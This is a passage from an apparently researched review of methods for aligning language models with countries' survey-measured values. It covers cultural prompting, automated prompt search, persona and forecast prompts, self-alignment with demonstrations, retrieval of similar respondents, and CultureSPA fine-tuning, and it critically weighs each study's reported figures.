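AlKhamissi and colleagues report the effect of the anthropological prompt only for Egypt, and their results for the United States cover only the ordinary persona. In their main experiment, which used four wordings per question, GPT-3.5 had a soft score of 66.0 for Americans and 47.1 for Egyptians when the questions were in English. The 2.7-point gain for Egypt is about a seventh of the gap between the two countries. Simply asking the questions in Arabic had raised the score by 3.1 points.

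It's hard to interpret this improvement without results for Americans. If the prompt also raised their scores, it may help models play any role, but if it lowered them, it may simply push answers away from the Western default. The new prompt also added both the seven considerations and the paragraph of reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not compare it with a prompt that asked for reasoning without the anthropology, so the reasoning alone might account for the gain.

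Researchers still use both of these handwritten prompts. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) uses Tao and colleagues' instruction almost word for word. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses the anthropological prompt but fills in only the person's nationality, so the model has to reason about class, age and family ties without any information about them.

### Letting a program write the prompt

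Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, had a program search for a better instruction. The researchers, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, used DSPy, a software framework that tries out different wordings of a prompt and keeps those that score best. The target model's weights stay the same throughout. The procedure had five steps:

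1. Divide the countries into five groups and set one group aside for testing.
2. Have a second language model, the proposer, write candidate instructions for answering as someone from a given country.
3. Have the target model answer the ten map questions for the remaining countries, using each candidate.
4. Calculate the average cultural map distance for each candidate, use the scores to guide the search, and keep the best instruction.
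5. Test that instruction on the countries set aside, then repeat the whole process until every group has served as the test group.

In symbols, the program looks for the instruction θ that minimizes the average distance over the set C of training countries:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/|C|) Σ d(c; θ)

Here d(c; θ) is the distance between country c's position and the model's position when it answers for that country under instruction θ. Unlike ordinary cultural prompting, the method needs survey results from other countries, but none from the target country.

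Eren and colleagues applied this to five open models and compared the results with a handwritten prompt, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. They tried two search methods, each with a small and a large proposer. The best combination was MIPROv2, the method that searches more widely, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the proposer. These are its average distances:

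| Model | No country named | Handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten prompt alone reduced the average distance by 29 to 56 percent, so Tao and colleagues' main result holds for open models from several developers. Optimizing the prompt further reduced the average across the five models, from 1.69 to 1.28. Llama 4 accounts for more than half of that improvement, and Llama 3.3 did better with the handwritten prompt. The other three combinations of search method and proposer clearly beat the handwritten prompt only on Llama 4, so a developer can't assume that an automatic search will find a better prompt than a person would.

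Eren and colleagues report that optimizing the prompt can improve the average match while leaving some countries poorly matched, and that some prompts made the match worse for particular countries or regions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the optimized prompt brought the model 4.29 units closer to Jordan than it was by default, but only 0.14 units closer to the United States. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement because they include runs in which the country was part of the training set.

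The test on unseen countries shows that an instruction can carry over from one set of countries to another, but not that the model used knowledge about each new country. The models' default positions are all on the self-expression side of the map, far from most countries, so an instruction that made every answer less individualistic, whatever the country, could also reduce the average distance for unseen countries. Placebo prompts, which add a detail that should not matter, and tests of steerability by researchers at MIT address this problem more directly.

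Another limitation is that Eren and colleagues tested the prompt on countries they had held back, but with the same ten questions the program had optimized it for. A prompt that works well for questions about national pride and signing petitions may not help with questions about corruption or raising children, and may be even less likely to help with long written answers.

### Four ways to mention a country

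A prompt can mention a country as the user's home, as the model's assumed identity, or as the subject of a prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues compared all three with a prompt that only translated the question. For Kenya, the English versions would be:

- **Language only:** the question, with no country named
- **User's country:** "I am from Kenya."
- **Persona:** "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
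- **Forecast:** "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

A prompt can change a model's answers without bringing them any closer to those of the country's people. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore measured two things:

movement = distance between the new answer and the default answer

progress = distance from the default answer to the survey − distance from the new answer to the survey

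The default answer is the model's answer in English with no country named. Progress can't be greater than movement, and it is negative if the new answer is farther from the survey than the default. The table gives the average movement for each prompt and, in brackets, progress as a percentage of movement, calculated from Wedgwood and colleagues' averages.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
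| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language only | 0.137 (−4%) | 0.105 (−10%) | 0.128 (9%) | 0.128 (−27%) |
| User's country | 0.166 (4%) | 0.150 (12%) | 0.168 (23%) | 0.169 (−4%) |
| Persona | 0.193 (16%) | 0.192 (10%) | 0.216 (27%) | 0.216 (9%) |
| Forecast | 0.261 (28%) | 0.209 (9%) | 0.238 (32%) | 0.255 (13%) |

Translation changed the answers by a fair amount, but three of the four models ended up slightly farther from the survey. Stating the user's country also produced little or no progress in GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Forecasting moved the answers most in every model, and in all but Claude it also had the highest percentage of progress. Claude's progress was 0.018 or 0.019 however the prompt mentioned the country, so the additional movement under the persona and forecast prompts brought its answers no closer to the survey.

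The prompts for non-English-speaking countries were also in the local language, so some of the movement in the last three rows comes from translation. The wording may also have affected the results. Every prompt, including the forecast, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure. That conflicts with asking it to predict someone else's answer, so a forecasting prompt without that instruction might do better.

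If a model's answers barely change after a user writes "I am from Kenya," that isn't necessarily a failure. The user hasn't asked the model to adapt its answers, and many users would not want it to change its opinions after learning where they live. Forecasting only produces an estimate of what other people think, so a developer who wants an assistant to give advice that fits Jordanian values would still have to get the model to act on that estimate.

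Forecasting did better than personas in all 13 combinations of country and language for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in only 7 for Claude. Gemini's overall progress was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, but Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the forecasting questions, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.4. Gemini refused many questions in Arabic.

Countries close to the default were difficult here too. GPT-5.4's average progress when forecasting was 0.073, but it was only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain. Qwen's answers moved away from the survey overall for all three, with about 40 percent getting worse and only about a quarter improving. Wedgwood and colleagues compared answers question by question, so errors could not cancel out as they can on the cultural map, and the map alone therefore does not explain the difficulty with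 these countries.

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that these countries need smaller and more selective changes, while models are better at large, familiar contrasts. The errors in GPT-5.4's forecasts fit that explanation. It ranked countries by religiosity fairly well, but it expected Argentines and Colombians to be more optimistic about science than the world average, and they were less optimistic. It also overestimated Indians' trust in institutions.

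Naming a country did not necessarily help a model built for that region more than it helped other models. For Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, forecasting moved the Arabic model Jais-2 away from the survey by an average of 0.022 and moved GPT-5.4 toward it by 0.114. Jais-2's small size, only 8 billion parameters, may matter more to this result than its Arabic training.

Studies of groups within one country suggest that how a prompt introduces a persona also matters. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models play Americans of different races and genders. The models matched the groups' survey answers better and produced fewer stereotypes in free writing when the prompt introduced the person through a short interview or used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of a label such as "a Hispanic woman". Lutz and colleagues suggest explicit labels may bring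 out stereotypes more readily. The same could be true of a country's name, although they tested only American groups.

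## Can a few survey answers bring out the rest of a culture's values?

A prompt that only names Romania leaves the model to work out what Romanians value. A developer who has some survey results for Romania can also include a few in the prompt and see whether the model infers the rest. Choenni and Shutova (2025) tested this in *Self-Alignment*, using five survey answers per prompt. Their method, self-alignment, relies on in-context learning.

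The hypothesis is that a country's values are linked and that models have learned the links. For example, in a country where most people say religion is important to them, views on divorce are likely to be more traditional. A handful of survey answers might therefore be enough for a model to infer the country's cultural profile and adjust its answers to other questions. This would also require the model to be good at in-context learning.

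### How self-alignment works

Choenni and Shutova used 237 statements that other researchers had made from questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each statement has a blank with two possible answers, such as "important" or "unimportant" in "Religion is _ to me". Many of the original questions have longer scales, so Choenni and Shutova added up the responses on each side of the scale and took the side with more responses as the majority answer. On a ten-point scale, for example, 1 to 5 counts as "disagree" and 6 to 10 as "agree".

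The procedure for one statement and one country is as follows:

1. Ask the model to fill the gap ten times, with no demonstrations in the prompt.
2. Compare the ten responses with the country's majority answer. If all ten match, leave the statement alone. If even one differs, the statement counts as misaligned.
3. For a misaligned statement, find the five most similar statements in the rest of the set.
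4. Complete those five with the country's majority answers.
5. Put the five demonstrations before the original statement, ask ten more times, and count the matches again.

Choenni and Shutova took ten responses because a model's answers vary between attempts with the settings people normally use. Taking twenty made little difference. The goal is for every response to match the majority answer, even on questions that divide the country.

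To find similar statements, they used chrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words two texts share, regardless of meaning. "Friends are important" and "Family is important" get a high score because their wording overlaps.

In one example, Llama 3 had to complete "I _ that immigration increases the risk of terrorism" for the United States. At first, its answers did not reliably match the American majority answer, "disagree". It answered "disagree" after five demonstrations were added to the prompt. In three of them, the speaker agreed that immigration raises employment, makes the culture more diverse or fills vacant jobs. In the other two, the speaker disagreed that it leads to more crime or to conflict in society. When asked to explain its answer, Llama 3 wrote that the earlier statements suggested a generally positive view of immigration, and that rejecting a link with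 terrorism was consistent with that view.

### Results in 14 languages

Choenni and Shutova tested five models in 14 languages, each model only in the languages it supports. They paired each language with one country whose answers the models were meant to match, such as Romanian with Romania, Urdu with Pakistan and English with the United States. The table gives the share of misaligned statements on which more of the ten responses matched the majority answer after the demonstrations than before.

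| Model | Misaligned in English, of 237 | Improved in English | Highest in another language | Lowest in another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 117 | 73% | 76% (Romanian) | 67% (German) |
| Mistral 7B | 103 | 70% | 67% (German) | 59% (Romanian) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 103 | 70% | 72% (German) | 53% (Bengali) |
| CommandR 35B | 97 | 65% | 72% (Vietnamese) | 59% (Korean, Indonesian) |
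| BLOOMz 7B | 197 | 51% | 69% (Greek) | 49% (Urdu) |

In English, Llama 3 improved on 73 percent of its misaligned statements, got worse on 18 percent and stayed the same on 9 percent. CommandR improved on fewer but got worse on only 8 percent. In some other languages, the method made models worse on a larger share of their misaligned statements, such as 33 percent for Mistral in Romanian and 39 percent for BLOOMz in Indonesian.

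BLOOMz, whose developers trained it on an unusually even mix of languages, improved on a larger share of statements in nine other languages than it did in English, so the results don't show a simple advantage for English. Because the language and the country always changed together, it's impossible to tell whether a low figure comes from weak language skills, poor knowledge of the country or less useful demonstrations.

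Choenni and Shutova also used Llama 3 in English to compare four ways of choosing the demonstrations:

- at random from all the statements
- at random from statements on the same survey topic
- by text overlap, within the same topic
- by text overlap, across all topics

Both random methods did worse than text overlap. Text overlap across all topics did best, producing the 73 percent figure. Shuffling the order of the five demonstrations did not change that figure.

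### What the percentages leave out

The share of statements that improved does not show by how much they improved. Choenni and Shutova therefore also calculated the reduction in error for each improved statement:

reduction = (original error − new error) / original error

If eight of ten responses were wrong at first and two are wrong afterwards, the reduction is (8 − 2)/8, or 75 percent. If one of ten was wrong and none is afterwards, the reduction is 100 percent, although only one response changed. Most of the reductions were between 80 and 100 percent for every selection method except fully random choice. These figures don't show that the correction was nearly complete, because the measure counts small corrections as much as large ones and leaves out the statements that got worse.

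The test may also have missed some harm. Llama 3 gave the American majority answer all ten times on 120 of the 237 statements, and Choenni and Shutova did not ask those again with demonstrations. The answers to those statements could only have stayed the same or got worse. Of the 117 statements they did ask again, about 85 improved and 21 got worse. For the losses to outnumber the gains, more than 64 of the other 120 would have had to get worse, which seems unlikely, but a smaller number could still have cancelled much of the benefit. The problem is smaller for BLOOMz, for which they left out only 40 English statements.

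Chance may also account for some of the improvement. Suppose a model gives the majority answer to a statement 90 percent of the time, and in the first round it does so in nine of ten responses, which makes the statement misaligned. If the researchers asked ten more times with the same prompt, the model would have a 35 percent chance of giving the majority answer all ten times and a 26 percent chance of giving it fewer than nine times. The statement would be more likely to improve than to get worse even though nothing had changed. Choenni and Shutova don't report repeating the original prompt to measure this effect.

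Chance is a much weaker explanation for CommandR's improvement, because the model usually gave the wrong answer in all or nearly all ten responses to a misaligned statement. Its improvement on 65 percent of these statements is therefore better evidence that the demonstrations had an effect than Llama 3's improvement on 73 percent. The poor results of random demonstrations also support an effect, since they suggest that the content of the demonstrations matters.

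### Recognizing a culture or following similar answers

The demonstrations can affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't use any knowledge of a culture. In the immigration example, someone who had never heard of the United States could give the right answer after reading the five statements. All five express a favorable view of immigration, and Llama 3 only had to extend that view to a sixth statement on the same topic.

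To recognize a cultural profile, a model would have to infer answers to less closely related questions, such as Americans' views on divorce from their views on immigration. The closest thing to a test of this is choosing demonstrations fully at random, because most of them then have little to do with the question. This was one of the weaker methods, which is easier to explain if the model follows closely related answers than if it recognizes a country from any five answers.

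In a few of its explanations, Llama 3 wrote that it had agreed with a statement because the previous statements were also agreed with. Choenni and Shutova describe such cases as rare, and caution that an explanation written after an answer may not reflect how the model reached it. That caution applies equally to the more sensible explanation about immigration.

Choosing demonstrations by wording can make such patterns more likely, because surveys repeat the same phrases across unrelated questions. For one statement about whether women are less corrupt than men, chrF++ picked two statements about men and women as leaders, but also three about the existence of God, heaven and hell. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses examples by meaning to predict an individual's survey answers. A language model first reduces each question to its topic, intent and main entities, which removes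 the standard survey phrases. The program then looks for the person's answers to questions with a similar meaning. The full method, which also answers related questions together in one prompt, was generally more accurate than asking one question at a time and used less than half as much text.

### Do models know which values go together?

Studies of individual people's values partly support the idea that models have learned such links. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 personal values. In people, some of these values tend to go together and others conflict. For example, someone who values independence highly usually values conformity less.

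The models' answers did not show this structure with an ordinary prompt, but they did when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. Across 300 runs with different assigned values, the correlations between the models' answers closely resembled those in data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The models could therefore infer much of a person's values from just one. But the prompt described that value directly, which is easier to use than a survey answer, and the links between these values are common to people in most societies. Recognizing a particular country, such as Thailand or Bolivia, would require knowing how it differs from others.

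Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that models' answers to different questions correlate differently from people's. Libovický had four small open models answer 143 World Values Survey questions in a single conversation, repeated the conversation many times, and treated each one as a respondent. Libovický then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated and compared the results with those for real respondents.

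On Libovický's measure, the patterns of correlation between answers differed by 0.64 to 0.95 from one country to another, while the models' patterns differed from Americans' by 1.17 to 2.13. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's were, but its correlations were 1.62 away from Americans' and stronger than those in people. Models can therefore match a country's answers to individual questions without reproducing how its people's values are related.

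These conversations did not start from any real person's answers, so they varied randomly. Libovický's results are good evidence of how models answer by default, but weaker evidence of what they can infer from demonstrations. Rozen and colleagues' experiment is closer to self-alignment in that respect.

Choenni and Shutova did not run a control in which the model sees the wrong demonstrations. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) ran one in *VISTA*, using individual American and British respondents. They put about 130 of a person's survey answers into Llama 3's prompt, asked the model to predict the person's other answers, and then repeated the test with somebody else's answers in the prompt. Predictions were better with the person's own answers, so the model was using information specific to that person.

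They also built a separate program that learned the links between values from 3,956 other respondents and used those links to adjust the model's activations. When this program chose which questions to ask, it needed only 6 percent of the questionnaire to keep 94 percent of the improvement it got from a person's full set of answers. A few well-chosen answers can evidently reveal a lot about someone's other values. But the program learned the links from survey data, so its success doesn't show that a language model already knows them.

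Links between survey answers should be easier to use for countries than for individuals, because national averages vary in a more orderly way, as the Inglehart-Welzel map illustrates. None of these three studies tested whether a model can use a few national averages to predict the others.

### A comparison on 18 countries

Xu and colleagues tested self-alignment as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model on its own answers. They used Llama 3 8B, as Choenni and Shutova had, but covered 18 countries and kept the survey's full answer scales. They chose the five demonstrations by text overlap within the same topic. In the prompt, they introduced these as answered questions that "can reflect your value system" and did not name the country.

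Self-alignment did so poorly when used this way that Xu and colleagues left its scores out of their main results. This suggests the original hypothesis may be wrong, because in this version the model had only the five answers to recognize the culture from.

The method did better when combined with cultural prompting. The table compares cultural alignment scores for a prompt that only names the country and one that also gives five survey answers. A higher score means closer alignment.

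| Country | Country named | Country named, with five answers | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bolivia | 60.42 | 68.77 | +8.35 |
| Thailand | 67.08 | 74.26 | +7.18 |
| India | 63.14 | 69.27 | +6.13 |
| China | 65.51 | 71.00 | +5.49 |
| Netherlands | 70.07 | 72.97 | +2.90 |
| Kenya | 60.09 | 62.23 | +2.14 |
| Brazil | 60.67 | 62.58 | +1.91 |
| Zimbabwe | 63.65 | 64.84 | +1.19 |
| Ethiopia | 61.92 | 62.76 | +0.84 |
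| Ukraine | 67.84 | 68.46 | +0.62 |
| Britain | 70.29 | 70.71 | +0.42 |
| Canada | 73.15 | 73.37 | +0.22 |
| Germany | 69.91 | 68.86 | −1.05 |
| Russia | 66.51 | 65.36 | −1.15 |
| Nigeria | 60.46 | 58.59 | −1.87 |
| New Zealand | 71.39 | 68.64 | −2.75 |
| Australia | 69.47 | 64.29 | −5.18 |
| United States | 70.31 | 64.97 | −5.34 |
| Average | 66.22 | 67.33 | +1.11 |

Scores rose for twelve countries and fell for six. The average gain came entirely from Bolivia, Thailand, India and China, and the other 14 countries fell by about half a point on average. Xu and colleagues also added the demonstrations to a different prompt, which asked the model to think about which cultures the target culture resembles and which it differs from. With that prompt, the same four countries gained about 5 to 7 points each, but the average across all 18 countries rose by only 0.16 points, from 67.50 to 67.66.

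The fall for the United States is surprising because Choenni and Shutova improved most of the misaligned American statements with the same model. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues counted every question, including those the model had already answered correctly. They also used the full scales, on which an answer can move to the wrong point without crossing the midpoint, and their score penalizes large errors heavily.

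Countries that start with high scores can lose more points. The seven that started highest, all of them rich Western countries, fell by an average of 1.5 points, while the other 11 gained an average of 2.8. But starting scores don't explain why the four African countries, which also started low, gained only about half a point on average.

One possible explanation is that copying works better for some countries than for others. Survey questions with similar wording often belong to the same series and share an answer scale. A model can score well by repeating the answers in its prompt if most people in a country give the same answer throughout a series, but it will make errors if their answers vary from question to question. Comparing the model with a simple rule that copies the answer to the most similar question would show how much this matters, but neither Choenni and Shutova nor Xu and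 colleagues did so.

### Turning answers into norms

Raw survey answers may also be hard for a model to use. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) had models turn the answers into general statements first. Wang and colleagues used the same 18 countries and score as Xu and colleagues, and always named the country. For each survey topic, the model received five questions with the country's majority answers. It wrote a norm for each question, such as that most Americans believe in life after death, and summarized the five in a broader norm. The prompt for other questions on that topic then included these norms.

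Wang and colleagues compared this with putting the five answers directly in the prompt, and with using norms that the model wrote after seeing only the names of the topic and the country. They tested three models that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering.

| Model | Country named | With five survey answers | With norms from the topic alone | With norms from the five answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
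| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.19 | 61.66 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 62.05 | 64.77 | 65.80 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 67.21 | 66.40 | 68.24 |

The raw answers lowered the two smaller models' scores and raised the largest model's. Norms based on the same answers raised all three scores, although the smallest model gained only 0.44 points. This suggests that the smaller models had trouble working out what the examples implied about other questions. Also, self-alignment uses the closest matches to each test question as examples, and this test did not.

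The norms written without survey answers help separate the effect of the model's existing knowledge from the effect of the survey. For R1-Qwen-14B, writing a country's norms without survey answers raised the score by 0.85 points, and basing them on real answers added another 1.84. For R1-Llama-8B, the corresponding gains were 0.64 and 1.03 points. So roughly two thirds of the total gain in these two models depended on the survey answers, and the rest came from knowledge the models could state without them.

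Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models all the answer options in order of popularity, but the resulting norms were less useful than those based on the majority answer alone. This may be partly because the score rewards only the majority answer.

### Retrieving the values of similar people

A prompt can contain descriptions of what particular people value instead of five majority answers. *ValuesRAG*, by Seo, Yuan and Bu, does this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to a model's prompt. The documents here are summaries of individual World Values Survey respondents.

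A language model first writes two summaries for each of the survey's roughly 97,000 respondents. One describes the person's values, based on answers to 207 questions, and the other describes their country, age, education, religion and other circumstances. To predict the answers of someone in a different survey, the program takes these steps:

1. It finds the 100 respondents whose circumstances are most similar to the person's.
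2. A second program ranks those 100 more carefully and keeps the best three.
3. The summaries of those three people's values go into the prompt, along with a description of the person.
4. The model compares the three with the person, reasons about how the person would respond, and chooses an answer.

In one example, the person was a 27-year-old Chinese man with a postgraduate education and no religion. The question was whether the number of children people have is a private matter in which the government should not interfere. The program retrieved three Chinese men aged 25 to 29. One man's summary mentioned personal autonomy and skepticism toward institutions, and another's mentioned the importance of family and cautious governance.

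Seo and colleagues tested the method on six regional surveys. They reduced every answer to one of the two sides of its scale, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o mini's answers that were correct.

| Survey region | Description of the person | Description and five random examples | ValuesRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 57.4 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
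| United States | 75.6 | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| China | 48.1 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 47.4 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 55.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| Average | 57.6 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

ValuesRAG was the most accurate method in every region. It beat using only a description of the person by 4.3 points on average, and by 3.2 points with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its absolute accuracy was less impressive. In Latin America it did about as well as random guessing, and Seo and colleagues don't report how accurate it would be to always give the most common answer to each question.

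Seo and colleagues also compared ValuesRAG with what they describe as Choenni and Shutova's method. With GPT-4o mini, a prompt with five examples but no description of the person scored only 51.2 percent, against 49.7 percent for a prompt with neither. But Seo and colleagues picked the five examples at random, and Choenni and Shutova had found that random examples work worse than similar ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well self-alignment works with similar examples.

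Adding more people did not help much. With GPT-4o mini, the average was 60.8 percent with one summary, 62.0 with three, 61.7 with five and 60.7 with ten. Less similar people probably add information that doesn't apply to the person in question.

Seo and colleagues' most revealing test of the idea of linked values used the World Values Survey. The prompt summarized a person's own answers to the 207 questions, so the model did not have to rely on similar people to predict that person's answers to 52 others. GPT-4o mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent when it had only a description of the person's circumstances. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 65.8 and 65.1 percent. A summary loses detail, and two-sided answers hide differences of degree, but a person's answers to 207 questions helped these models predict the other 52 little more than the person's country,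 age, religion and other circumstances did.

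## Can a model be trained on its own answers about a culture?

Fine-tuning a model on a culture's values usually takes outside data. Xu and colleagues' method, CultureSPA (short for self-pluralising culture alignment), instead uses answers the model itself gave while playing people from different countries. The trained model still needs the country's name in the prompt, so the training is meant to improve how it responds to that name.

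### How CultureSPA builds its training data

Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and the same 18 countries on which they tested self-alignment. The procedure has six steps:

1. Show the model five questions on one topic and ask it to write a new one. Three of the five come from a set of 260 World Values Survey questions, without their answers, and two from questions the model has already written. Repeat until there are 1,000 new questions on each of 13 topics.
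2. Remove duplicates and questions with badly formatted options. This took out 153 of the 13,000.
3. Have the model answer each remaining question once with no culture named, as "a real person with your own set of values".
4. Have it answer each question again as a person from each of the 18 countries.
5. Compare each country's answer with the default answer, and keep it only if the two differ.
6. Fine-tune the model on the answers that remain, with the country named in each prompt.

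Step 4 produced about 231,000 answers, and 62,127 remained after step 5. Naming a country therefore changed roughly 27 percent of the answers. The changes were most common for countries in Asia and Africa and least common for the United States. They were also more common on questions about religion, security, corruption and the economy than on questions about happiness.

One question Llama 3 wrote is what a person mainly relies on in a moral dilemma: (1) their own moral compass, (2) religious teachings or (3) the values of their community. Suppose the model picks 1 by default, 2 when answering as a Nigerian, 3 as a Thai and 1 as a Dutch person. CultureSPA adds the Nigerian and Thai answers to the training data and drops the Dutch one, which matches the default. Nobody checks whether most Nigerians would pick 2, and the survey can't be used to check because the model made up the question.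 Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of 260 questions, and 88.5 percent passed all its checks on wording and topic, but those checks didn't cover the answers.

### Small gains over a prompt

Xu and colleagues' prompt, which they call cross-culture thinking, compares the target culture with three similar cultures and three different ones, naming each. They used it both to prompt a model during testing and to replace the ordinary prompt in step 4, where it produced 77,086 training examples. The table gives the average cultural alignment score over the 18 countries.

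| Prompt used in the test | Untrained model | Basic training | Training with cross-culture thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Cross-culture thinking | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Country named, with five survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Cross-culture thinking, with five survey answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Basic training raised the score by 1.07 points when the prompt only named the country. The cross-culture prompt raised it by 1.28 points without training, and training added only another 0.27 points. The highest score in the table, 69.11, comes from a prompt that contains five of the target country's real survey answers. The best score without those answers is 68.01.

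Basic training lowered the scores of four countries: Ethiopia by 1.45 points, Germany by 0.83, China by 0.41 and New Zealand by 0.14. Xu and colleagues describe the improvements as more stable for underrepresented cultures, particularly African ones, but the results of basic training give this little support. Kenya and Nigeria gained more than two points each, but so did the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The seven rich Western countries gained 1.2 points on average and the other eleven gained 1.0. The claim fits better with the results of training with cross-culture thinking, where the other eleven countries gained 2.3 points on average and the Western ones gained 1.0.

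It isn't clear that cross-culture thinking relies only on the model's own knowledge. The model is told to think for a moment but to return only a number, so it can't write out any reasoning. The prompt mostly adds the names of six countries, which Xu and colleagues supplied without explaining how they chose them. The countries listed as similar to Bolivia are Zimbabwe, India and Ukraine, and those listed for Brazil are the United States, Ukraine and Kenya. Few people would guess these groupings, and they may reflect which countries gave similar answers in the survey. If so, the prompt contains some survey information, and the score of 67.50 doesn't measure the model's knowledge alone. Bolivia gained 3.65 points from this prompt, more than any other country.

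The gain from training was larger on Mistral 7B, another small open model. Its average rose from 61.7 to 65.6, and all 18 countries improved. But the largest gains were for Britain (58.0 to 67.1) and Germany (61.9 to 70.6), and a model trained mostly on Western text should already know more about these countries than about many others. Before this training, Mistral scored 71.0 for the United States, so its low score for Britain looks more like trouble answering the survey than ignorance of British values. Training may have fixed some of that trouble.

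Other variations had little effect on Llama 3. Starting from 13 survey questions instead of 260 gave a score of 67.28, almost the same as before, and generating four times as much training data raised it only to 67.53. One model trained on all 18 countries scored 67.29, while separate models for each country averaged 66.75. Xu and colleagues suggest that the joint model learns how cultures relate to one another, but it also had about 18 times as many examples, which could fully explain the difference. With only a fifth of the data, the joint model scored 65.52, lower than with no training.

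The training slightly lowered Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, from 79.30 to 77.94. Its general knowledge hardly changed.

### Are the changed answers the accurate ones?

CultureSPA depends on step 5, which keeps only the answers that changed when the prompt named a country. To test this choice, Xu and colleagues made three training sets of equal size, containing changed answers, unchanged answers or a random mixture of both. Unchanged answers improved the match for a few countries the model already favored, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, but made it clearly worse for Asia and Africa. The random mixture helped a range of countries. Changed answers worked best, especially for underrepresented cultures.

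Xu and colleagues conclude that answers a model gives regardless of the country are more likely to reflect its bias, while answers that adapt to the country are more likely to be accurate. The experiment is weak evidence for this. An unchanged answer can be correct: if Llama 3 answers that family is very important both by default and as a Kenyan, it is probably right about Kenya. But training only on unchanged answers teaches a model to ignore the country's name, because the name makes no difference in thousands of examples. That would hurt results for the countries farthest from the default even if every training answer were true.

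The same reasoning applies to training on the changed answers, which teaches the model to move away from its default when the prompt names a country. This raises the average score as long as the changes are in the right direction often enough, though many of the individual answers could still be stereotypes. A model that answers as if nearly all Nigerians settle moral questions by religious teaching will score better on Nigeria than one that answers as if Nigerians were Swedes, even if the first model exaggerates. There is also reason to doubt that most changes are improvements, because Wedgwood and colleagues found that only a small part of the change caused by such a prompt brought answers closer to the survey.

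Xu and colleagues don't report how often a changed answer was closer to the country's majority answer than the default was. This direct check would have been easy, because they had the real answers to the 260 original questions.

Training on the random mixture improved the score, which is the strangest of the three results. The mixture consists of answers the model already gives to the same prompt, in about the same proportions, so it can't have taught the model anything new about the countries. My best guess is that such training makes the model's answers more consistent. Whatever the cause, some of CultureSPA's gain may not come from picking culturally revealing answers.

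In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested CultureSPA while developing a competing method. They prompted the model with descriptions of groups in 14 countries, such as married rural women, and compared the probability it gave each answer option with the share of that group who chose it in a survey. For most countries they used a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme. Their scores also run up to 100 but are not comparable with the cultural alignment score. CultureSPA raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 81.25 to 81.61 when the prompt gave one detail about the group besides the country, and made no difference when it gave four. On Qwen3-8B it lowered the average from 78.74 to 76.73.

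Llama 3.1's average stayed flat, but results for individual countries showed large changes in both directions. With two details in the prompt, Nigeria gained 3.7 points and Ethiopia 3.2, while New Zealand lost 2.2 and Britain 1.8. One would expect this if the training mainly pushes answers away from the Western default.

Methods that learned from real survey distributions did much better in the same test. One existing method gained 3.2 points on Llama 3.1, and Luo and colleagues' own gained 4.6. But training on only the most common survey answer in each group lowered the average by about a point, probably because it makes a model too certain of one option. CultureSPA also trains on single answers, so it may have the same problem. That doesn't explain the result on Qwen3, where training on the most common answers helped slightly and CultureSPA made results worse. Luo and colleagues generally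 used the same training settings for every method, which may not have suited CultureSPA.

### Training on role-played conversations

People learn much of their culture by watching and talking to others, not by filling in questionnaires. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to imitate this with a method called CLCA. It trains small models on conversations between invented characters in China, Germany, Britain, Mexico and Japan:

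1. GPT-4 adapts everyday situations to each country, for example by moving a conversation from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou.
2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the characters, each with a private goal.
3. GPT-4 judges the conversations, and the program discards the bad ones. This left 509 conversations from 1,056 situations, each played twice.
4. A model labels the speaker's intent in each turn and notes any cultural expectation behind it.
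5. The small model trains on two tasks, continuing the conversations and stating the intents.

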